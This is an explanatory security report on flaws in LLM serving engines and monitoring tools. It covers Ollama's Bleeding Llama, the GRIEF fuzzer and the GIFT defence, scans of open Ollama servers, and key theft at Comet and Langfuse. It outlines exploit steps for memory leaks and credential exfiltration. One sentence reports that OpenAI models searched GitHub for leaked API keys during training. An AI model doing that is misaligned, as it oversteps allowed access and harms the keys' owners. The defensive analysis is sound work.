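Switching to a plain data format is a more thorough fix than NVIDIA's check, which blocks people without the key but still lets anyone who steals it send a pickle that runs code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the ZeroMQ library for Python also addressed the issue. Copying code between projects slows such fixes, because a fix in the original project doesn't reach the copies and a CVE for vLLM doesn't alert people who run SGLang.

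Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. This is weak evidence of vulnerable engines, because the greeting Oligo searched for shows that a program uses ZeroMQ but not whether it uses pickle.

Unsafe deserialization flaws were still appearing a year later. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists a critical one in the engine LightLLM, published in September 2026. On October 7 the security company JFrog disclosed another in LMCache, a cache server that speeds up engines such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server unpickles part of a message before checking the message's type. An attacker can run code with a single message, and in the project's official container images that code has full administrative rights. No fix was available at the time.

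By default, LMCache's server listens only on its own machine, so other machines can't connect to it. But the project's example deployment for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, makes the server listen on every network interface. Operators often start from a project's example, so a secure default does little good if the example overrides it.

Removing pickle doesn't make an open internal port safe either. llama.cpp, an engine written mainly in C and C++, has a server that lets one machine do calculations for another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw, published in November 2026, that lets anyone who can reach this server write to memory addresses they choose and crash the server or run code. The assumption, as in the pickle cases, was that only friendly machines would connect.

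### Data that users send

A firewall can protect an engine's internal ports, but the engine still has to accept requests from its users. vLLM lets users send prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model would otherwise compute from the prompt's text. The server loaded this data in PyTorch's restricted mode, so a malicious pickle could not simply call `os.system`. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) describes how the data could still do damage.

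The attack uses a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. Since version 2.8.0, PyTorch by default has not checked that those positions fall inside the tensor. An attacker could supply a position outside it, and when vLLM expanded the tensor to full size, it wrote a number into memory outside the tensor. This could crash the server and possibly let the attacker run code. The attacker needed only ordinary access to the API (the interface through which programs send requests). The restricted mode worked as intended, and the vulnerability came from the changed default in PyTorch, which vLLM depends on.

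vLLM listed the flaw as fixed in version 0.11.1. In January 2026 a follow-up, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called that fix insufficient because it only turned prompt embeddings off by default. Operators who turned them back on could still suffer crashes. The feature caused trouble again in July. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a request that shuts down the whole server if the model uses a particular method of encoding positions. Any authorized user could send it.

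### Bleeding Llama

Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482, severity 9.1), an Ollama flaw named by the security company Cyera, lets an attacker steal data from the server's memory by uploading a model. Ollama lets callers build a new model from an uploaded GGUF file and convert its numbers to another precision. Ollama worked out how many numbers to convert by multiplying each tensor's dimensions, as stated in the file's header, but never checked that the file contained that many.

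Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this in three API calls:

1. The attacker uploads a small file whose header declares a tensor of a million numbers.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from it. The conversion reads past the end of the real data into neighbouring memory and saves whatever is there in the new model file.
3. The attacker tells Ollama to push the model to a registry. Ollama accepts a web address as part of a model's name, so it sends the file to the attacker's server.

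Most conversions lose precision, which would garble the stolen data, so Cyera declared the numbers as 16-bit and asked for 32-bit, a conversion that loses nothing. In its demonstration, the file contained other users' prompts, system prompts and the server's environment variables. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading outside its own data, but the conversion code used Go's `unsafe` package, which turns that protection off.

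None of the three calls required a login. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but Ollama's documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1, an address that only the same machine can reach. Container installations may explain the difference, because software in a container normally has to listen beyond 127.0.0.1 to be reachable from outside the container. On a laptop with the documented default, someone on another machine could not have made the calls directly.

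Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and sent a reminder on February 13. On February 25 Ollama acknowledged it, shared a proposed fix and asked the researcher to obtain a CVE number independently. The next day the researcher warned that users wouldn't know the fix was urgent if it wasn't labelled as a security patch. The researcher applied on March 2 to MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, and still had no number on April 26. The researcher then asked Echo, another numbering authority, which assigned one in two days. The CVE record appeared on May 1 and Cyera's article on May 2.

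The proposed fix for the Ollama flaw took 23 days, and the CVE number came about two months later. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives 0.17.1 as the first safe version. An operator who upgrades only when a scanner reports a CVE would have had no prompt to install it until May. CISA also could not have listed the flaw before it had a CVE number. Cyera advised operators of exposed servers to install the patch and replace their API keys.

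### Why users of one engine can affect each other

Bleeding Llama exposed several people's prompts at once because those people shared a server. Serving engines share memory and other resources among users, mainly to make good use of expensive graphics processors (GPUs).

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that it uses to produce later tokens. The engine stores these in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. vLLM divides this cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. If two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can use the same blocks for both. It also batches requests, so the GPU works on many users' requests in the same step, and a scheduler selects which ones to include.

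Suppose two customers of the online shop ask questions at the same time. The engine may process them in one batch and reuse the cached opening instructions for both. This is safe if the engine never mixes up their blocks and neither request can delay the other. A mistake in the table or the scheduler can break that separation even when both requests are valid.

In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an ordinary caching library, not a KV cache, showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In October 2026 a GitHub user alleged that LMCache gives unauthenticated callers access to other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News reported the allegation.

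### GRIEF: searching for failures between requests

Testing one request at a time can't find such mistakes. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests many requests together. A fuzzer feeds a program many varied inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF's input is a timed request trace, a script of what several clients send and when. Unlike the traces in a monitoring platform, it is written before the requests happen. The script can also make clients wait, cancel a request or disconnect.

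GRIEF changes the timing of these scripts so that different requests end up in the same batch. It also adds, removes or alters events, and joins pieces of different scripts, such as a part that fills the cache followed by one that puts the cache under pressure. It keeps the scripts that produce unusual behaviour and alters them further. Some requests carry a label that guarantees the same prompt in every run, so a different prompt can't be the cause if their answers change.

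A changed answer still doesn't prove a bug. Tiny rounding differences can tip a model from one word to another when both are almost equally likely. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious script with random word choice turned off and finds the first position where the two outputs differ. It then compares the original token *y* with the replayed token *y′*, using the probabilities from the replay:

Δ = log P(*y′*) − log P(*y*)

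If *y* is still among the replay's top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. Otherwise it counts the difference as real. For some features, it also tracks how the engine assigns cache blocks and reports a suspicious assignment pattern only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeat runs.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Their summary table, however, adds up to 13:

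| Failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows others | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The confirmed column adds up to 10, so the discrepancy affects only the unconfirmed findings. The confirmed total is the better number to rely on anyway.

#### Wrong answers

One of the confirmed bugs, CVE-2026-7141, corrupts the KV cache. To measure its effect, the researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a harmless request and ten times alongside a request that triggers the bug. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 more from her own mother. The model gave the correct answer, 87, in all ten solo runs. With the trigger request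 alongside, it answered 63 every time, in fluent prose that left out the friend's 24 outfits. The harmless request did not cause such errors.

A later test in the paper suggests that this bug doesn't leak data between requests, although the paper first describes the victim's output as containing a value copied from another request. When the researchers replaced the trigger with two unrelated prompts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. If the wrong values came from the attacker's text, they should have changed with it. The attacker in this test can corrupt an answer but can't control the result, and the researchers don't assume that the attacker can choose the victim.

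Such an error would be hard to notice. At the online shop, the monitoring platform would record a correct prompt, a normal response time and a well-written reply with the wrong refund in it, so an engineer would probably blame the model.

#### Delays and crashes

In another test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM while a single attacker repeatedly sent one valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, clients typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of a reply. During 47 minutes of attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors at any point, and waits returned to normal when the attack stopped.

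Zhao and colleagues put the increase at 1,361-fold, although the two medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures leave out requests that never got a token, but the small model and fast GPU also inflate the ratio by making the normal wait very short. A large model that normally takes half a second would show a much smaller multiple for the same 18.8 seconds, so the near-total loss of service is the more telling result.

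The cause was in the engine's main loop, which runs on the CPU and hands out work to the GPU. The attacker's request gave this loop more to do at each step, and the operating system repeatedly paused it. All users' requests depend on the same loop, so everyone waited while the GPU sat partly idle. A fairer scheduler inside the engine wouldn't help, because it can't make decisions while the loop is paused. Limiting how many requests each user can run at once wouldn't help either, because the attacker needs only one. Operators could restrict the request options that trigger the problem, but the researchers withheld the details to protect servers without a fix.

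GRIEF also found a way to crash SGLang in about two minutes. The server was using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customize a shared model for different customers. The script combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, a mixture of adapters and a burst of requests for one of them. SGLang could handle each of these conditions separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set that was loaded, and the process shut down. The server answered requests normally for a while before the crash, so the logs from just before it contained little information about the cause. A developer can reproduce the crash in about ten seconds with the recorded script.

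The researchers ran all these tests on their own machines, using vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1. The results don't show that anyone has attacked a commercial service this way, and a provider that gives each customer a separate server would avoid most of the danger. But such short runs found ten confirmed bugs in two widely used engines, which suggests that developers had not tested this kind of interaction much.

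### GIFT: keeping users' data apart

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, propose a defence that assumes attackers will sometimes take over the engine. To show the risk, they exploited the vLLM model-loading flaw CVE-2025-24357. Once they could run code in the engine, they replaced the function that looks up a request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first user's blocks. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the server greeted both as Alice, even though the GPU had run only its normal programs.

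GIFT prevents the engine from reading users' data. This is possible because the engine mostly decides where data should go and when, which doesn't require reading it. Each user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The engine schedules the encrypted tokens as usual. A small separate program, the monitor, runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. It decrypts the tokens, sends them to the GPU and encrypts the results with the user's key before returning them to the engine.

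The monitor also records which user owns each section of GPU memory. Before it starts any GPU program, it applies a rule describing how the program moves data from input to output. If the program would mix two users' data, the monitor blocks it. In the Alice and Bob attack, it would stop Alice's cache blocks from being combined with Bob's request. Checking every GPU instruction would make the system several times slower, so GIFT works out the rules in advance and checks them on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

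In tests on servers with NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced the number of requests vLLM could process by at most 4.1%. For DistServe, a research engine, the loss was at most 2.3%. GIFT used up to 1.24 extra processor cores and less than 130 MB of memory. A stronger version, GIFT-CC, uses special hardware to hide data from the cloud provider too. Compared with an unprotected engine, its loss was up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique in which the engine drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Most of that loss comes from the hardware's own encryption. When GIFT was added to an engine already running on such hardware, the loss was at most 2.4%.

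These overheads are low for protection that survives a break-in, but the protection may have other drawbacks. The rule that each piece of memory has one owner seems to prevent two users from sharing the cached start of a prompt, and Shi and colleagues don't list such sharing among the features they turned on for the tests. The overhead could exceed 4% for a service with long standard instructions. Developers also have to work out by hand how each new GPU program moves data, with software to check the result. The researchers have done this for 29 families of programs.

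At the online shop, Langflow writes the prompt instead of the customer's device, adding the order record and the refund policy. Langflow would therefore need the encryption keys, and an attacker who took over its server could read everything before GIFT was applied.

GIFT would also stop only some of the failures that GRIEF found. Shi and colleagues exclude denial of service, so the delays and the SGLang crash remain possible. The monitor should catch a cache error that mixes two users' blocks, but not one that damages a user's answer without crossing an ownership boundary. Shi and colleagues also exclude the correctness of answers, because they assume users can detect seriously wrong output. GRIEF's maths test makes that assumption doubtful, because a user who didn't know the answer was 87 would have had little reason to question 63.

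## How many AI servers are open to anyone on the internet?

Exploiting Bleeding Llama required no login, so the danger depended on how many Ollama servers strangers could reach. At any one time, the number is probably around 10,000. Three scans between September 2025 and November 2026 found between about 7,700 and 12,300, while a fourth found more than 25,000. Published totals for all kinds of AI software are much larger, up to 320,102, but they include many servers that may require a login.

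Anyone on the internet can reach an exposed server. An open server is an exposed server that also carries out visitors' requests without a login. The online shop's website has to be exposed, for example, but its Langflow server shouldn't let visitors edit the flows. Exposed servers are easy to find because most tools have a recognizable page title or reply. Checking whether a server is open takes another request, which researchers often send to only a sample of the servers they find.

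### The largest totals

The figure of 320,102 comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. The researchers looked for 15 tools in FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet. They recognized Ollama, for instance, by its usual port and the text "Ollama is running". By April 20, 2025, they had 155,423 matches for Ollama and 164,679 for the other tools.

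Some of those other tools have many uses besides LLMs. The total includes 24,531 matches for Jupyter Notebook, a general environment for running Python, and 4,526 for FastAPI, a framework for building any kind of web service.

The researchers then sampled the matches for 13 of the tools and sent requests without logging in. These are the results for six of them:

| Tool | Matches | Sample | Answered without a login |
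|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Gradio, for web demonstrations | 9,729 | 370 | 60 (16%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 36 (10%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (2.8%) |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |

Applying the 80% to every Ollama match would give about 125,000 open servers, far more than any single-day scan has found. Out-of-date records can't explain most of the difference, because four out of five sampled records led to a server that answered. Decoys may explain more of it, because they also answer. FOFA also seems to list some machines many times. For example, 6,206 matches under the domain nellasushi.es led to only two network addresses.

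Hou and colleagues think such clusters come from automated hosting that reuses one setup, and they list vLLM among the tools that recur in them. Some of the vLLM matches may therefore be duplicates or not working vLLM servers. The 2.8% figure doesn't show that the other 97% had a login.

In a newer count, Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found 267,915 servers with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). By comparison, exposure of industrial control systems rose 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Censys made both AI counts, so the growth is probably real unless the company learned to recognize more products in between.

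However, 113,926 of those servers run n8n, a workflow tool that connects services such as Slack and Google Drive to AI models and stores the credentials for them. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable, but many of these servers ran software with known flaws. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, or about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw.

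*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a smaller count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% were behind an HTTP authentication gate, which normally stops a visitor before any page loads. The other 98% could include tools that show their own login page, so 98% probably overstates the share that are open.

### Counting over months or on one day

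SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. SentinelLABS puts this persistent core at about 23,000 hosts.

Many of the hosts were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. Home connections often change address, so one computer could appear in the total several times. The figure of 175,108 is a reasonable count of the addresses that had an exposed Ollama server at some point in those months, but an attacker on any given day would have found far fewer.

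Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025, close to the size of the persistent core. More than half were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of hosts offered 49 or more separate services. No host at Hetzner, the next-largest provider, offered more than 26. An ordinary server rarely needs 49 public services, but having that many helps a decoy attract more kinds of attack. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, leaving about 10,600. Even this figure may be somewhat high, because the cutoff wouldn't catch a decoy that imitates only Ollama.

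Later scans used other methods. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 servers that required no login in February 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reports over 25,000 in April, found through Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the most recent scan, by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, found 7,675 open servers.

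| Source | Period | What the count covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Matching records in FOFA | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | All hosts seen during the period | 175,108 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts on one day | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | The same day, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
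| insecurestack | April 2026 | Matching records in Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The counts in this table don't establish a trend. In September 2025, Cisco Talos found 1,139 servers through Shodan, while Censys found 21,100 hosts. Most of the servers missing from Cisco's count were apparently already online but not recognized by Shodan. This weakens insecurestack's argument that better indexing by Shodan can't on its own explain the 22-fold increase from Cisco's count to 25,000.

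### Does an exposed server do what strangers ask?

The measured share of open servers depends on the request used to test them. In the Huazhong sample, 75% of Ollama servers responded to a request for a list of their models, but only 57% responded to a request to generate text. Censys sent the 10,600 servers in its study two questions, "What is your purpose?" and "Could you remind me what your prompt is?", trying every model that each server listed. About 1,500 servers, or 14%, answered at least one.

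The security company Intruder got a higher response rate. Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that had already listed a model without requiring a login, and 31% replied. The other 69% may have been too slow, short of memory or fake, so their failure to reply isn't good evidence that they were protected. Censys likewise couldn't tell whether timeouts explained some of its missing answers.

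Intruder searched public logs of website certificates for addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm" and for the names of popular tools, and found about a million exposed services. This method misses servers that have only a numerical address, and Hou and colleagues found no valid domain for more than 210,000 of their matches. Intruder's sample therefore over-represents servers with domain names, which may be better maintained than the rest.

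Marr gives counts for four tools. The rates below are slightly too high because the totals are minimums:

| Tool | Open | Exposed | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 1,652 | Over 5,200 | 32% |
| Langflow | 25 | Over 300 | 8% |
| Flowise | 92 | Over 2,650 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | 24 | Over 12,000 | 0.2% |

Default settings probably explain much of the gap between Ollama and the other three. Ollama's local server has no built-in login. An operator who wants one has to add a proxy, a separate program that checks each visitor before passing on the request. Users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder turned down a contributor's working code for one and recommended a proxy. He later explained that people need different kinds of authentication and that the project wants to stay focused on serving models. LeakIX accepts that a proxy works but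 argues that thousands of open servers show how few people set one up.

Default settings explain less about the other tools. Langflow logs users in automatically by default, but only 8% of the Langflow servers in Intruder's sample were open, so most operators must have changed the setting or added protection. Marr writes that many of the AI projects Intruder examined have no authentication on a fresh installation, but doesn't say whether Flowise or Open WebUI is among them. The low rate for Open WebUI seems reliable, since the Huazhong researchers also got an answer from only 2 of 381. Each tool's audience may also matter, because a chat interface is meant to be shared and its operator has an obvious reason to set up accounts, while someone who installs Ollama on one computer may never consider that others could connect to it.

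### Where Ollama listens

Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is public by default, while SentinelLABS writes that it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Each description is correct for a different way of installing Ollama.

An ordinary Ollama installation uses the documented default address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. An operator who wants to use the model from another computer therefore has to change the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting. Many set it to 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network address the machine has, including its public address if it has one.

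By contrast, the server in Ollama's official container image listens on 0.0.0.0 by default, according to *Probllama*, Wiz's 2024 analysis of an Ollama flaw. This alone doesn't expose the server, because a container has its own private network. But the command in Ollama's installation instructions includes `-p 11434:11434`, which connects a port on the host machine to the one in the container. Because this option doesn't specify a host address, Docker, the software that runs the container, makes the port available to the outside world. Docker's documentation warns that publishing ports this way is "insecure by default". With `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, only the host machine could connect.

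A firewall or home router may still block outsiders, but anyone who follows the official container instructions on a rented server with a public address and no firewall creates an open Ollama server. LeakIX believes most people install Ollama through Docker but gives no figures. The scans don't separate containers from other installations, so it's unclear how many operators changed `OLLAMA_HOST` and how many copied the official Docker command.

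### What an open server gives a stranger

Most obviously, a stranger can use the server's computing time, sending prompts to the model while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented GPU. SentinelLABS points out that this suits spam and phishing, which need large amounts of text, and that nobody is watching for abuse as a commercial provider would. Some of the servers have expensive hardware, including one LeakIX found running a model that took up 42 GB of graphics memory. Intruder also found 518 models that were connections to well-known commercial models, so a stranger who used one could be spending the owner's money with another company.

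Some of these servers appear to be in use. In a sample of 254 servers in the European Union, insecurestack found that 8–12% had a model loaded in memory at any given time. Ollama normally unloads a model after five minutes without use, so someone had probably used those servers very recently. The scan couldn't show whether that person was the owner.

A stranger can also change what is on the server. Ollama's interface accepts requests to download new models, delete installed ones, send a private model to another server and create a model with new standing instructions. insecurestack confirmed on its own server that deletion requires no credentials. If the online shop ran its chatbot on an open Ollama server, an outsider could probably replace the model with one with the same name but different instructions. The chatbot would keep working, so the shop might not notice until customers received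 strange answers.

Old flaws also become easier to exploit. To exploit CVE-2024-37032, which Wiz found, an attacker tells the server to download a model from a registry that the attacker controls. The model's description contains a false file path, and Ollama writes the attacker's file there without checking the path. The attacker uses this flaw first to plant a program library, then to add it to a system list of libraries that every new process loads. A chat request then makes Ollama start a new process, which runs the attacker's code. When Ollama runs from its container image, that code has full administrative rights within the container.

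Ollama's developers wrote a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the flaw and released it three days later, on May 8, 2024. In February 2026, LeakIX still found roughly 1,000 servers running vulnerable versions. Requiring a login would have kept strangers from reaching the flaw, though it wouldn't have removed it.

SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk, because more than 48% of the hosts it observed advertised support for it. However, a model that supports tools can only write a request to use one, and the application connected to the model normally carries it out. A stranger who contacts Ollama directly may therefore get back only the text of the request. The danger is greater when the exposed server is the application itself. For example, Intruder found an open Flowise server with tools for writing files and running code.

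### Who visits

Decoy servers give the best view of what visitors try to do. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) describes 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses accounted for 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days starting December 28, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were attacking Ollama.

Those two addresses tested more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family, with harmless prompts such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?" The answers would show which model was responding without raising an alarm. GreyNoise thinks the visitor was looking for misconfigured proxies that give access to paid commercial models. It regards the visitor as a professional attacker building a list of targets, because it had previously seen the two addresses exploiting more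 than 200 other vulnerabilities. The decoys recorded only the search, and GreyNoise doesn't report that anyone used the list.

In a second campaign, visitors used server-side request forgery, asking Ollama to download a "model" from an address they chose. Each address records incoming connections, which would confirm that the forgery had worked. GreyNoise thinks the visitors were probably security researchers or bug hunters, since such addresses are standard in their work. The campaign used 62 network addresses in 27 countries, with a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas.

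Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports that the company's own decoys received a few dozen requests using the same technique, from three addresses, in March and April. Zenity Labs suspects malicious intent rather than research, partly because security services had already flagged the addresses as malicious. However, one of the three is an exit point of the anonymity network Tor, which many unrelated people share, so its reputation is weak evidence about who sent these requests. Neither company saw the next step, in which an attacker could use differences in the server's error messages to map the private network behind it. The flaw, CVE-2026-5530, had no patch when Zenity Labs published.

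By late 2026 there were more visitors. The fraud-detection company Vectoral ran 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests to them from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request came within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests were only for information about the server, such as its version or its list of models. Requests for a model to generate something came from around 6% of the addresses, or nearly 700. Some of these visitors may have been testing the server, as GreyNoise's were, so this is an upper limit on how many were trying to use the computing time.

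Rapid7's November scan also found signs of outside access on servers other than its own decoys. Of the 7,675 open servers, 4,209 had such signs in their model lists. Of those, 3,091 had marker names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, sometimes including the server's own address, and 1,817 had models that came from a bare network address instead of a normal registry. The markers show that someone could write to the server, but not what else that person did. A stranger who only ran prompts would have left nothing in the model list, and LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default. Some of the other 3,466 servers may therefore have had visitors that neither Rapid7 nor the owner could detect.

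## Why do attackers target gateways and monitoring platforms?

Attackers target gateways and monitoring platforms mainly because one break-in can give them keys for several model providers. In 2026 intruders copied keys from a running LiteLLM gateway, took 29 keys from Comet, the company that makes Opik, and probably reached keys that customers had stored with Braintrust. Monitoring platforms also hold traces full of private text. The public accounts of these intrusions describe stolen keys but not stolen traces. If traces were stolen, though, a company couldn't take back its customers' messages the way it can replace a key.

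### What these tools hold

The online shop's LiteLLM server holds provider keys, virtual keys, the master key and the password for its own database. Prompts and replies also pass through it, which a commentator quoted by SC Media considers crucial.

A monitoring platform needs provider keys if it calls models itself. Opik does this for two features, according to Comet's *AI Providers*. In the Playground, engineers try out prompts on different models. In online evaluation, a second model grades the answers in the traces. For example, if the shop wants to know whether its chatbot follows the refund policy, Opik can use the shop's key to send each recorded answer to a model for grading.

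A website can store a password as a one-way fingerprint because it only has to check whether the password is right. A gateway or monitoring platform has to send the provider key with each request, so it must be able to recover the original. Encryption protects the key if someone steals the database, but it doesn't help if someone can make the running program use the key in the wrong place.

A stolen key is easy to use because the thief looks like the customer to the provider (Paganini, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, 2026). Attackers also move quickly. About four and a half hours after someone uploaded a poisoned LiteLLM package in October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). The same month, the coding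 tool OpenCode announced a breach of its Console service that may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4% of its users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed in September that some of its models, too, had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

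### How changing an address gives away a key

In a monitoring platform, a connection to a model provider consists mainly of a key and a base URL, the address where the platform sends its requests. Users sometimes have a good reason to change the address, for example to use a model on their own servers. The platform hides the key once someone has saved it, so other users can't read it on the screen. But they may be able to steal it if the platform lets them change the address without entering the key again:

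1. An administrator saves the company's provider key in a connection.
2. Another user, or an intruder using that person's account, changes the base URL to a server they control and leaves the hidden key in place.
3. The platform sends a request to the new address with the stored key attached, as it would for a real provider.
4. The attacker's server records the key.

Langfuse had this flaw from version 3.68.0 until the fix in 3.167.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026). The attacker needed the "member" role in a project. Langfuse's documentation shows that the platform checks the key when someone sets up a connection. This test request sent the key to the attacker's server, so the attacker didn't have to wait for the next grading job.

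The flaw has a severity score of only 5.3, or "Medium". The score is low partly because the attacker needs an account, but also because it is based on a low loss of confidentiality and no harm to systems beyond Langfuse. This seems too lenient, since the thief can use the key in the company's account with OpenAI or another provider. An operator who patches the highest-scoring flaws first would fix this one late.

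### The intrusion at Comet

Opik had a similar flaw, and an intruder used it against Comet itself from October 24 to 26, 2026. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the intrusion based on Comet's own notice. The intruder had an API key from an inactive user account, which gave access to a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. From there, the intruder obtained 29 of Comet's OpenAI and Anthropic keys and tried the same flaw on other Comet systems. Comet says it has no evidence that the inactive user's key leaked from its own systems.

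Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its repairs are a strong clue. Opik now requires users to enter the key again whenever they change a provider's address. The developers added this rule to the open-source code on October 26, with a note that describes changing the address while keeping the old key as "the credential-exfiltration shape the rule exists to prevent". The Langfuse advisory had described the same kind of attack in May.

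The inactive account had no administrator rights, but the intruder may not have needed them. According to Comet's documentation, ordinary members with a suitable role can open the provider settings. It isn't clear whether the inactive account had such a role or whether the intruder used other accounts created during the attack.

Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet says access logs, including those for every account the intruder created, show that the intruder did not touch customers' data, accounts or provider keys. That is reasonable evidence, but the company's own monitoring had missed the attack. Comet has since added alerts for changes to provider settings and for unusual outgoing traffic.

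The intrusion did not affect companies that run Opik themselves, but earlier open-source releases contained the flaw. Comet says that an attacker needs an account with permission to edit provider settings, and that self-hosted Opik doesn't let the public sign up by default. Brinsa points out that these limits offer little protection on a standard installation, where authentication is off and Opik treats every request as coming from an authorized user. Under Opik's security policy, operators should regard anyone who can reach the API as an administrator. On a standard installation, a stranger on the network could have changed the address without an account.

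Upgrading adds the rule about entering the key again, which stops an attacker from stealing a stored key. Comet also introduced a check on which addresses Opik may contact, to stop attackers from using Opik to reach internal systems (server-side request forgery). The two standard installation methods, Docker Compose and Helm, set this check to "relaxed", which turns off the protection but is convenient for companies whose models run on a private network. Arize warns users of its monitoring tool, Phoenix, about server-side request forgery because Phoenix also sends requests to addresses that users choose.

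### LangSmith and MLflow

The LangSmith flaw CVE-2026-25750 also involved a base URL, but the attacker didn't need an account, and the exposed secret was a session token, the temporary credential that keeps someone logged in. LangSmith Studio, an interface for developers, can fetch data from a server named in the page's web address. An attacker could create a link that named their own server and get a logged-in user to open it. The user's browser would then send the token to the attacker.

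According to MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), the stolen token expired after five minutes, though an attacker could trick the same user again. Before it expired, the attacker could do anything the user could do in that workspace. Five minutes is probably enough for a script to copy many traces. Miggo Security, which found the flaw, says a user's token could also be stolen if they visited a website that opened the malicious link automatically.

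The Langfuse flaw has a lower severity score than the LangSmith flaw (5.3 versus 8.5), even though a provider key stolen through Langfuse works until someone revokes it. The Langfuse score is lower partly because the attacker needs an account. The LangSmith score also reflects a high rating for possible data loss.

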